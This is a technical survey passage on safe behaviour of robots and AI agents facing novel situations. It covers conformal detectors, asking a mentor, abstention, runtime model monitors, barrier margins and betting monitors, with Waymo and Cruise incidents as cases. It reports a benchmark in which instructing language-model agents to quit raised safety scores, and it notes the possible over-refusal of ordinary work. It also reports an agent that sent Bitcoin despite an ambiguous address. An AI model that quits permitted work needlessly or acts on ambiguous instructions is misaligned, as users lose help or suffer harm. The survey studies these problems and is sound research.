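Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability and let the detector learn from its mistakes. Let m be the target error rate and m_t the rate the detector aims for at step t. After each step it updates

m_{t+1} = m_t + γ · (m − err_t)

where err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Applied to misses, a lower m_t makes the detector flag more, and below zero it flags everything.

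Suppose m and γ are both 0.05 and the detector starts at m₁ = 0.05. One miss lowers the value to 0.0025, and a second lowers it to −0.045. The detector then flags everything for the next 18 steps, while the value rises back to 0 by 0.0025 per step. It keeps its average on target by flagging too much after it has already missed.

Gibbs and Candès prove that for any sequence of inputs, however the world changes, the average error over the first T steps satisfies

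|average error − m| ≤ (max{m₁, 1 − m₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

With the numbers above and T = 100, the right side is 1 / 5 = 0.2, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate over the first 100 steps is at most 25%. This limit applies to a badly chosen start, m₁ = 0.95. For a detector that starts at its target, the same derivation gives a tighter limit of 7%. For the first step, both calculations give limits above 100%, which guarantee nothing.

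The method works well over long periods. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict ranges for stock price volatility, with a target error rate of 10%. Over two-year windows, the error rate of the adaptive ranges stayed close to the target, including during the 2008 financial crisis, when the error rate of a fixed method strayed far from it.

An average error rate means something different for a household robot than for a stock forecast. If each push counts as a step and only 1% of pushes are hazardous, the robot can miss every hazard and still be well below a 5% target. The update would even make it more permissive. If only hazards count as steps, a 7% limit over 100 steps allows the robot to miss seven hazards, which could mean seven fires.

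The robot also has to find out about each error. That is easy for prediction errors, which Cao and Bansal's filter measures after every step, but a crushed battery may start to burn hours later. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that recalibrating without labels can't replace this missing feedback. It constructs two worlds with identical unlabeled data, so a label-free method must choose its threshold the same way in both. For the robot, an unusual score might come from cardboard in winter light or from a new kind of object. Without a further assumption, no such method can both adapt to the first and keep its full ability to detect the second.

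Later versions improve the speed of adjustment more than the type of guarantee. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) lets the steps shrink over time, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises earlier predictions, but both prove limits on long-run averages. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) includes limits for short periods, but they require additional smoothness assumptions about the distribution of the scores.

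### What a new object does to each premise

| Guarantee | Premise | Effect of a new object |
|---|---|---|
| No misses, and few false alarms with enough data | New inputs are more than a known distance from familiar ones, in the space the detector uses | The bowl satisfies the premise, but the battery pack breaks it |
| At most 5% false alarms | Familiar inputs are exchangeable with the calibration examples | The premise still holds, but the guarantee doesn't cover the object |
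| At most 5% misses | Hazards are exchangeable with the recorded ones | A new kind of hazard breaks the premise |
| A long-run error rate near 5% | The detector learns of every error in time to adjust | The premise holds if the harm shows at once, but the first harm comes before any adjustment |

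## What an agent can do once it has noticed something new

A detector's alarm helps only if the agent then does something safer than it had planned. There are four common options. The agent can stop, retreat to a situation it knows, ask a person, or abstain, which means leaving the doubtful action undone and carrying on with other work. Each relies on an assumption that can be false, even for a robot that has correctly flagged a battery pack:

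| Response | What it assumes | How it can fail for the tidying robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still harms nobody, and the situation won't get worse | The robot stops in a doorway while a damaged pack heats up |
| Retreat | The way back is safe | The pack is caught under a wheel, and the robot drags it along |
| Ask | Someone answers correctly and in time | The owner sees a brown sleeve and answers that it is packaging |
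| Abstain | Leaving the thing alone costs little | The pack stays beside a hot radiator |

### A theorem about asking for help

Asking for help is the option with the strongest theoretical support. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent can avoid irreparable harm almost as well as its human mentor while asking for help on a share of steps that falls toward zero.

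In this setting, the agent receives an input x_t at each of T steps. It either picks an action or asks the mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the chance that action y on input x avoids catastrophe at that step, provided none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these payoffs, so small risks compound. *Regret* is the product for the mentor's actions minus the product for the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people find out only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

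The central assumption is *local generalization*. Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where L is a constant. In words, what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe here as what the mentor would do here. With L = 0.5 and two inputs 0.1 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points.

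This assumption is not enough on its own. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies at random, so asking about one section teaches the agent nothing about the others. An agent that faces a million inputs and asks the mentor 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It takes the riskier action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is never in danger. Plaut and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

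They therefore also assume that the mentor follows some policy from a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the class, each with a weight.
2. At random steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
3. At the other steps, it draws a candidate at random, with heavier ones more likely, and notes which action that candidate proposes.
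4. It then searches its memory for the most similar input on which the mentor took *that same action*. If even this input is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks, follows the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Suppose the tidying robot remembers only two of its mentor's actions: pushing cardboard, at (0, 0), and leaving a glass alone, at (1, 1). When a candidate proposes pushing the porcelain bowl, at (0, 1), the nearest remembered push is at distance 1, so the robot asks the mentor. After the mentor leaves the bowl alone, the robot can leave the next bowl alone without asking, but it will still ask before pushing one.

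The proof limits the number of mistakes and the cost of each. Learning from the mentor's answers keeps mistakes rare. The distance check ensures that any mistaken action was the mentor's own choice for a similar input, so local generalization limits the damage. With n numbers per input, the mistakes grow roughly like T^(1/(2n+1)), while the cost of each shrinks like T^(−2/(2n+1)). Their product therefore shrinks. Here are the growth rates for two features, with L = 1 and without constants and logarithmic factors:

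| Steps | Mistakes | Extra risk per mistake | Total extra risk | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 32,000 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 1 billion |

The share of steps with a request falls from 32% to 10%. Each row describes an agent set up for a run of that length, so the theorem doesn't imply that a given robot's total risk falls as it works. With ten features instead of two, the agent in the second row would ask on 58% of its steps and still have a total extra risk of 33%.

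### Why the proof needs each assumption

Without local generalization, one wrong action could make catastrophe certain. The agent would have to make no mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even under their other assumptions.

The class of policies has to be simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which means that an adversary who chooses each input in response to the agent's behavior can force only a limited number of mistakes. Many simple classes don't meet this condition. Suppose the mentor pushes everything below a certain weight. An adversary can keep presenting objects that weigh more than the heaviest one known to be safe and less than the lightest one known to be unsafe, and the agent may be wrong every time.

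For such classes, a finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are also *smooth*, which means that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely (ten times if σ = 0.1). This prevents anyone from placing every input right next to the boundary. The distribution can still change at every step, so unlike a conformal guarantee, the theorem doesn't require new inputs to resemble old ones, but the agent has to ask more often when the inputs are more varied.

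The mentor must answer before the agent has to act. The mentor should also almost always be safe, because regret compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent that copies a mentor's fatal error has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if no safe mentor exists for it.

### Whether similarity has to be measured in learned features

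In the proof, the inputs can be any list of numbers that describes the situation, so they don't have to be learned features. The algorithm uses them only to find the nearest stored example. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a novelty detector's score could serve as the measure of distance. But whether local generalization holds depends on which measure is used.

The inequality fails for the tidying robot's two features. The mentor pushes cardboard but would leave a battery pack alone, and both objects have the same feature values. Suppose that pushing the pack lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.9. The left side of the inequality is then 0.9 and the right side is L · 0, so no value of L satisfies it. The robot doesn't ask the mentor about the pack because it finds a remembered push at distance 0.

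In raw camera images, a visible pack is at least some minimum distance from a box, so a large enough L exists. If that distance is 0.01, L must be at least 90, and the limit on regret grows in proportion to L. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels also contains 196,608 numbers, and with n that large, the guaranteed rates barely improve however long the robot works. This measure also fails when a pack is hidden inside a cardboard box.

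People can also design the measure. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays in a follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as a single number would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together, and local generalization could fail. A better encoding would separate them. Plaut and colleagues stress that the agent needs only the distance to its nearest stored example, not the encoding itself, and that even this is "far from trivial".

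The features needn't be learned, but the measure has to make dangerous differences large while using few numbers. For a danger nobody has thought of, the theorem leaves this problem to the detector. In the CoinRun experiments, Deep SVDD did no better than asking at random, which suggests that current detectors may not meet this requirement.

### When actions change what comes next

In the original theorem, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. In the follow-up by Plaut and colleagues, it must also earn reward in a world where its actions determine which states it can still reach. They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads permanently to high reward and another to low reward. An agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot tell beforehand which is which.

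With a mentor, they prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the rate of asking again falls to zero. The agent has one run, with no resets, and may never meet the same state twice. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a learner that receives the correct action after every step, and show that it still learns well if it receives the answer only at random steps.
2. Add the rule of asking about unfamiliar inputs, and show that the resulting agent avoids catastrophe.
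3. Show that any agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

The last step works because the agent never observes the payoffs. Its behavior can't depend on them, so a single run satisfies the guarantee for every definition of catastrophe that obeys local generalization. The proof can therefore use definitions chosen according to where each action leads.

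This result uses a stricter standard than the asymptotic optimality Cohen and colleagues studied, which doesn't penalize an agent for falling into a trap. The mentor starts from the same place as the agent, so if the mentor would have avoided the trap, the agent's losses inside it count as regret.

### Abstaining without a mentor

A person may be unavailable or too slow to help. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has to manage alone. At each step it either *commits*, following a policy it learned earlier, or abstains and gets a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The origin represents a fully familiar input, where committing is worthwhile, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. If that reward is 1 at the origin and L = 2, it is at least 0.5 at a distance of 0.25 but could be as low as −199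 at a distance of 100.

An agent needs some caution, because one that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if far-off inputs are common enough. But caution can't always succeed. Suppose all of 1,000 inputs lie at a distance of 1,000, and L = 1. Committing might gain 1 every time, or it might lose 999, and the agent can't tell which without a test. A single test could lose almost as much as the whole run could gain, but never testing could forgo a gain of 1,000.

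The algorithm abstains on everything outside a trusted region, whose radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, T (about 6.9 for 1,000 steps). It divides the region into small cells and keeps committing in each cell until the average reward there is low enough to show that committing is harmful on average, even after allowing for chance and for differences within the cell. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret per step goes to zero, though very slowly when there are many features.

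This agent is quite bold inside the trusted region. If cardboard is the origin, the porcelain bowl is at a distance of 1, well within the radius, so the robot would push bowls until it had enough evidence to stop. The algorithm allows such losses because they are small compared with what the agent can gain over a long run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model doesn't include errors that stay irreparable however long the run is. A house fire is such an error, because no amount of tidying can make up for it.

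The agent never learns anything outside the region, just as a robot that always avoids the acrylic block never finds out that pushing it is harmless. The approach also depends on the model's assumption that abstaining is safe.

### Telling language-model agents to quit

Language-model agents can stop without a new algorithm if someone tells them to. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

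The team tested three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. The second told the agent that it could quit at any time. The third ordered it to quit in situations such as when it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. The third prompt also told the agent not to quit if it had a clearly safe alternative. A separate language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

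Offering only the option to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 points. The order raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. In the Bitcoin example, the agent with only the option noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway, while the agent given the order quit and asked which address was right.

The averages combine very different results:

| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety with the order to quit | Change in helpfulness | Tasks on which it quit |
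|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open models mostly did not follow the order, which brought the average changes in both scores closer to zero.

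Trading some helpfulness for safety is still worthwhile on these tasks, but the tasks favor quitting. Each has a built-in risk, and the simulator makes that risk likely to matter. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before quitting was mentioned, so their scores had little room to fall. An agent that quits before using any risky tool also gets a high safety score automatically. The study doesn't measure how often the same instruction would make agents abandon ordinary, harmless work. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse tool and suggest that agents should also learn to ask for clarification or permission.

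Quitting also requires the model to recognize a reason to quit. An agent that is confident there is only one Bitcoin address sees no reason to, just as the tidying robot sees no reason to stop for a battery pack it classifies as cardboard. Quitting ends the task in this benchmark, but on a street the car is still there after the agent quits.

### A blackout in San Francisco

Robotaxis are a good test of these assumptions because they stop, pull over and ask remote workers for help on streets they share with other people. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

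According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a blackout. The cars sometimes ask a person to confirm their choice first, and the blackout caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed the answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and had the cars pull over before returning them to their depots in waves.

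A backlog of requests can grow quickly. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five, but a blackout raises the number they receive to 40. After half an hour, 600 requests would be waiting, and a car that asked then would wait 30 minutes for an answer. Yet the fleet's average wait for the year would barely change.

The theorem on asking for help doesn't cover this situation, because it counts one agent's requests over a whole run and assumes that the mentor answers each immediately. In a fleet, the same event is new to every car at the same moment, so requests can be rare on average but still arrive together. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Someone may have had to free them in a certain order, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

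Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next blackout, but it won't help much in a different kind of emergency.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Six vehicles passed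 the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

The school bus case shows that help can be wrong even when a robotaxi stops, asks a clear question and gets an answer. Under the theorem, the car did nothing wrong, because it did what its mentor told it. The case is not evidence about novelty, since a school bus is not new to a robotaxi. A correct answer may be harder to get when the object is unfamiliar to both the car and the person.

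The cars have also passed school buses because of their own software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on while its signals were still on. Waymo told the regulator that every affected car had the corrected software by November 17, 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarizes a later filing in which NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The review is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. By March 2026, the NTSB had published only preliminary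 findings on the Austin case and was still investigating.

### When stopping does harm

In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles. After its cars entered flooded streets in Atlanta in May, it paused service in six cities, as AccuWeather reported in *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

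In San Francisco on November 18, 2026, the problem was instead that cars stopped and got in the way. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes still open. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions another that stood in a flooded crosswalk, forcing drivers to go around it, and a third that stopped in the road and told its passenger to stay inside. It is unclear whether the changes after the spring floods made the cars more hesitant. Stopping before deep water is far better than driving in, but a stopped car can still obstruct other people, including emergency crews.

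Many cars can also stop at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) notes that at least a hundred robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu had halted abruptly in traffic the month before. Liaw and Plaut's model always gives abstaining a reward of 0. But when a car abstains by stopping in a traffic lane, the reward is negative, and it gets worse as more cars stop.

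Abstaining causes less disruption before the car sets out, because a car in a depot doesn't block anyone. Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m. that day, and The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a registry of incidents, reports that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. This caution relies on a weather forecast and doesn't need each car to recognize a flood, but it works only for dangers that people can predict.

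Waymo has also restricted its cars to more familiar roads. In 2026 its software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. The company restricted freeway driving until a remedy was ready, according to a recall letter from NHTSA. After Waymo made corrections, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on November 5. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. The ban remains until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. A restriction like this is dependable because it doesn't require the car to detect anything new, but someone has to decide when the system is ready to return.

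### When pulling over does harm

Pulling over clears the lane, but the car decides to do it using the same perception that may have just failed. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. In a recall report that November, Cruise told NHTSA that its software had misclassified the crash as a side collision and so moved the car out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

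Pulling over can be sensible after a side collision but is disastrous if a person is under the car, and the software's description of the crash didn't distinguish the two cases. In the terms used earlier, the fiber was contaminated for pulling over but clean for standing still. Safety filters have the same problem, because their guarantee assumes a fallback that works. If the fallback depends on features, a gap in those features can disable both the rule and the fallback.

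Designers can instead choose the fallback that does the least harm across all the scenes the features might fail to tell apart. After a collision, that probably means staying put until a person has checked around and under the car. During a blackout, the same rule leaves the car stopped in the intersection.

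## When a safety proof made in a closed model stops applying

The guarantees behind safety filters and their fallbacks are proofs about a *closed model*, a description that fixes in advance which states, changes and harms are possible. When a new object appears in the house, the model may no longer describe the house, so the proof may not apply there even though it is still valid for the model.

### The form of the proof

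Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, write the result of such a proof as

A → [α*] S

A stands for the starting conditions, such as the robot standing still. α is one round of the model, in which the controller picks an action and the world responds. The star repeats the round any number of times, the square brackets mean "after every possible run", and S means that the agent is outside the failure set. In words, an agent that starts in A never enters the failure set, as long as the real environment does only what α allows. The formula does not include that last condition, which only observation can support.

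Engineers usually prove the formula with an *invariant* J, a condition that has three properties:

1. J holds at the start (A → J).
2. If J holds before a round, it also holds after every possible outcome of the round (J → [α] J).
3. J rules out failure (J → S).

Suppose the tidying robot must never run into a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall and v its speed, and assume in the model that the brakes reduce the speed by at least B = 2 meters per second every second. The robot needs at most v²/(2B) meters to stop, so a suitable invariant is d ≥ v²/(2B). At 1 meter per second, it needs at most 0.25 meters. The controller lets the robot keep driving only if the invariant will still hold a moment later, and otherwise brakes. The robot therefore stops in time in every run of the model, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

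The designers can extend this model to include objects. Every object is glass or cardboard, the learned constraint forbids pushing glass, and the failure set contains broken objects and collisions with walls. If anything goes wrong, the robot brakes and switches off its motors.

### Five premises and what breaks them

The extended proof applies to a real house only if five premises are true there. A novelty leaves a *trace* if it produces an observation that no run of the model could produce.

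| Premise | Novelty that breaks it | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents every state | A porcelain bowl, which is neither glass nor cardboard | Yes, because its features, (0, 1), fit neither |
| The dynamics stay within the stated bounds | A polished floor, on which the brakes work half as well | Yes, but only once the robot brakes |
| The failure set names every harm | A battery pack that burns when crushed | None before the fire |
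| The features preserve safety | A drinking glass packed in a cardboard box | None in the features before the push |
| The fallback is safe | A ramp, on which the robot rolls away with its motors off | Yes, but only once the fallback has begun |

The premise about the failure set is the hardest to check, because it concerns what people care about rather than what happens. Suppose the designers had added battery packs to the model, with the correct weight and friction, and given the encoder a feature for them. The robot could still crush a pack and set it on fire while every measurement matched the model's predictions. The proof would remain true, because the robot would have broken no listed object and hit no wall.

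For the original tidying robot, the battery pack breaks three premises, because it is also missing from the model and has the same features as cardboard.

### A margin for model error

Engineers can protect a proof against small errors in the dynamics. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, show how to do this for a controller that works on features. They start with a *barrier function* h over the features, which is zero or higher only where the features indicate safety. Under the world model, the controller keeps

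rate of change of h ≥ −k · h

where k is a positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never drops below zero.

The real system moves somewhat differently. Let γ be the largest difference between the actual motion of the features and the predicted motion, over a chosen set of real states. Let L be the steepness of h, meaning the most it can change per unit of distance in feature space. The model's error can then make h fall faster by at most L · γ:

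rate of change of h ≥ −k · h − L · γ

When h reaches −Lγ/k, the right side is zero, so h can't fall further. The real system is therefore safe if no unsafe state has features with h ≥ −Lγ/k.

Lutkus and colleagues tested this on two simulated vehicles that had to stay at least 4.5 units apart. One drives straight at constant speed, and the controlled vehicle has to avoid it. The hand-written encoder keeps only the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. A disturbance that the model doesn't include can change the vehicle's motion by up to 1. With L = 1 and k = 2, the margin is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the team designed the barrier for a distance of 5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the vehicles toward each other, and the controlled vehicle still reached its target without coming closer than 4.5.

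If the disturbance were 3 instead of 1, the same formula would guarantee a distance of only 5 − 3/2 = 3.5. The proof depends on the limit of 1, which Lutkus and colleagues assumed. In their other case study, a cart that balances a pole, they estimated γ as 0.0183 by checking a grid of simulated states. They acknowledge that this illustrates how to apply the theorem but doesn't rigorously verify the cart's behavior.

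Neither method gives a value of γ for an unseen object. γ is a maximum over states the designers have specified, and measurements on glass and cardboard don't limit the prediction error for anything else. Designers could assume a very large error, but the margin grows in proportion. To allow for a disturbance of 10, the two vehicles would have to stay 9.5 apart. A larger k would shrink the margin, but the vehicle would then need stronger motors.

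The theorem also requires that no unsafe state shares its features with the region the controller allows. The battery pack violates this condition for the tidying robot, because it puts an unsafe state at (0, 0), and a more accurate world model wouldn't help. Mootz and colleagues replace the condition with a second margin. They use the fiber defect D, the largest drop in true safety among states with the same features, and prove that

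true safety ≥ −(Lγ/k + D)

The bound applies if the barrier never overstates the safety of the reference state in each fiber. Because the bound is negative, the barrier guarantees nothing until designers build both margins into it. In cart-and-pole experiments, Mootz and colleagues estimated whether the margins left any usable track. With k = 4, the margins did so for 29 of the 30 encoders trained to retain the cart's position, but for none of the 29 usable encoders trained without this goal. With k = 1, which makes the margin for model error four times as large, they left usable track for only 3 of the 30 trained to retain position.

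For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, a finite margin exists exactly when safety doesn't depend on any part of the state that is hidden from the encoder and grows by itself. Designers can check this condition before they train a controller, but they need the system's equations, which they don't have for an object nobody has listed.

*From Points to Sets* (2026) extends the approach of Lutkus and colleagues to slightly inaccurate sensors. It passes a set of possible states through the encoder and evaluates the barrier at the worst one. This covers measurement errors within a known range. Mistaking a battery pack for cardboard is a different kind of error, and the set would include the battery pack only if the designers had put it there.

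### Checking the model while the robot runs

If designers can't bound the model's error in advance, the robot can check for errors as it works. *ModelPlex*, a method in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the checks from the model and proves them correct. A *controller monitor* checks whether the model's controller could have chosen the proposed action. A *model monitor* checks whether any run of the model leads from one measurement to the next. In an example from Mitsch and Platzer, a quantity x grows in the model at the rate x² + x. A reading of 2 followed by 3 is consistent with the model, but 2 followed by 1 is not, because x can only rise from 2.

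A monitor that checks only the safety condition detects a violation too late to prevent it, as does a classifier of present failures. If a car must stay at least one foot from other cars, the monitor has to check the stopping distance instead. Mitsch and Platzer note that suspending a program after a violation may be enough for ordinary software, but not for a physical system, because nobody can reverse time in the physical world.

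Two theorems establish what a fallback can do after an alarm. If the controller picks an action that the model forbids, the fallback can replace the action before it takes effect, and the invariant still holds. If the physical world departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only from its effects. By the second theorem, the invariant would have held if the fallback had started at the beginning of the round and the world had then followed the model.

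The polished floor shows how much weaker this second guarantee is. Suppose the robot drives at 1 meter per second and starts to brake 0.3 meters from the wall, which is enough according to the model. A tenth of a second later, the model allows a speed of at most 0.8 meters per second, but the robot measures 0.9, so the monitor correctly raises an alarm. By then the robot is 0.205 meters from the wall and needs 0.405 meters to stop on this floor, so it hits the wall.

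Mitsch and Platzer also cover imprecise sensors and actuators, such as wheels that slip. The monitor then has to infer the quantity that matters from how other quantities change over time. But even with perfect sensors, these monitors check only whether events fit the model. Engineers use the failure set only in the proof, before the robot is deployed, so a robot that crushes a battery pack with permitted movements passes both checks.

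### Keeping several models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start the agent with several candidate models because a single model is easy to get wrong. Each candidate has its own controller and safety proof. Designers can generate candidates by editing an existing model, for example by adding a disturbance or making a stationary obstacle move, and the software updates the proof to match.

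At every step, the agent may take only actions that are safe under all remaining candidate models, and it discards any model that contradicts the latest observation. In an invented example, the tidying robot has one model for carpet, where braking slows it by 4 meters per second every second, and one for wood, where braking slows it by 2. At a speed of 1 meter per second, it needs 0.125 meters to stop on carpet and 0.25 meters on wood, so it stays at least 0.25 meters from walls. If it brakes and slows by 4, it discards the wood model and can then approach walls more closely.

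The safety theorem assumes that one of the initial candidate models is accurate. Observation never contradicts that model, so the agent never discards it and never takes an action that is unsafe according to it. Fulton and Platzer add a version in which the agent prefers informative actions among those that are safe according to every candidate. If such an action can expose each wrong model in every state, the chance that any wrong model survives goes to zero over time.

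The method was tested on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration was off by an unknown factor that could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, it had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method. The candidates included the correct factor, as the theorem requires.

If no candidate is accurate, the theorem guarantees nothing, and three different things can go wrong:

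- **No model is left.** On the polished floor, the robot slows by only 1 meter per second every second. The first time it brakes, it discards both models. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe under every remaining model, and with no models left, every action meets that condition. Designers therefore have to add a rule that triggers a fallback when the list is empty.
- **The right model is already gone.** A robot that discards the model for wood while on carpet will keep too little distance when it rolls onto a wooden floor. Neither model was accurate for the whole house. Fulton and Platzer's version for tasks with several stages restores all candidates at the start of each stage, which would help if the robot knew when the floor changes.
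- **A wrong model survives.** If every candidate describes only how objects move, pushing a battery pack contradicts none of them, and they all agree that the push is safe.

### Betting against the model

The models in these examples set firm limits on what can happen, so a single observation can refute them. Many learned models instead predict probabilities and allow almost any single outcome, so one observation rarely refutes them. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that accumulate evidence over many steps.

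The running example is an agent that tries to move left or right along a line of cells. In the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the agent slips one cell the other way. But the real environment has a wind that the model leaves out, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%.

The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on every step. For a move to the right, one possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if the agent slips. A bet is *fair* if it doesn't increase the wealth on average under any probability the model allows. The most favorable of these is 0.85, which gives an average of

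0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

so the bet is fair. If the model is correct, the chance that a series of fair bets ever multiplies the wealth by 20 is at most 1/20. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

In the real environment, an agent that always moves right succeeds 95% of the time. The logarithm of the wealth then grows per step by an average of

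0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

The wealth grows by about 4.5% a step, so it reaches 20 after about ln 20 / 0.045 ≈ 67 steps. A bolder bet that pays 1.18 for a success and nothing for a slip has a higher average payoff, but it loses everything at the first slip.

If the unmodeled wind also brings a 1% chance of irreversible harm at each step, the chance of such harm during the 67 steps before the alarm is about 49%. Even if every move succeeds, this bet needs 32 steps to reach a wealth of 20. An alarm at a wealth of 2 would take only about 16 steps on average, but it would raise the limit on false alarms to 50%. Another type of monitor wouldn't avoid this trade-off. Kurečka and colleagues prove that for any monitor, some betting monitor with the same limit on false alarms never raises its alarm later. Their proof covers models that, like this one, allow a range of probabilities with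 flat boundaries.

The alarm goes off at once when the robot observes something the model gives zero probability. If the monitor receives the tidying robot's features, a porcelain bowl at (0, 1) triggers the alarm immediately. But a battery pack at (0, 0) that slides like cardboard produces exactly the observations the model predicts, so no bet on them can profit.

### A systematic error that cancels out

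The speed of an alarm depends on what information the bets use. Kurečka and colleagues compared several designs on a line of 13 cells with an agent that moves left 90% of the time:

| What the bets depend on | Steps to alarm with the best fixed setting | Steps to alarm while learning how to bet |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities, for comparison | 130 | not applicable |
| The agent's position before and after the move | 175 | 350 |
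| The probability the model gave to each outcome | 650 | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for each cell and action | not given | 2,100 |

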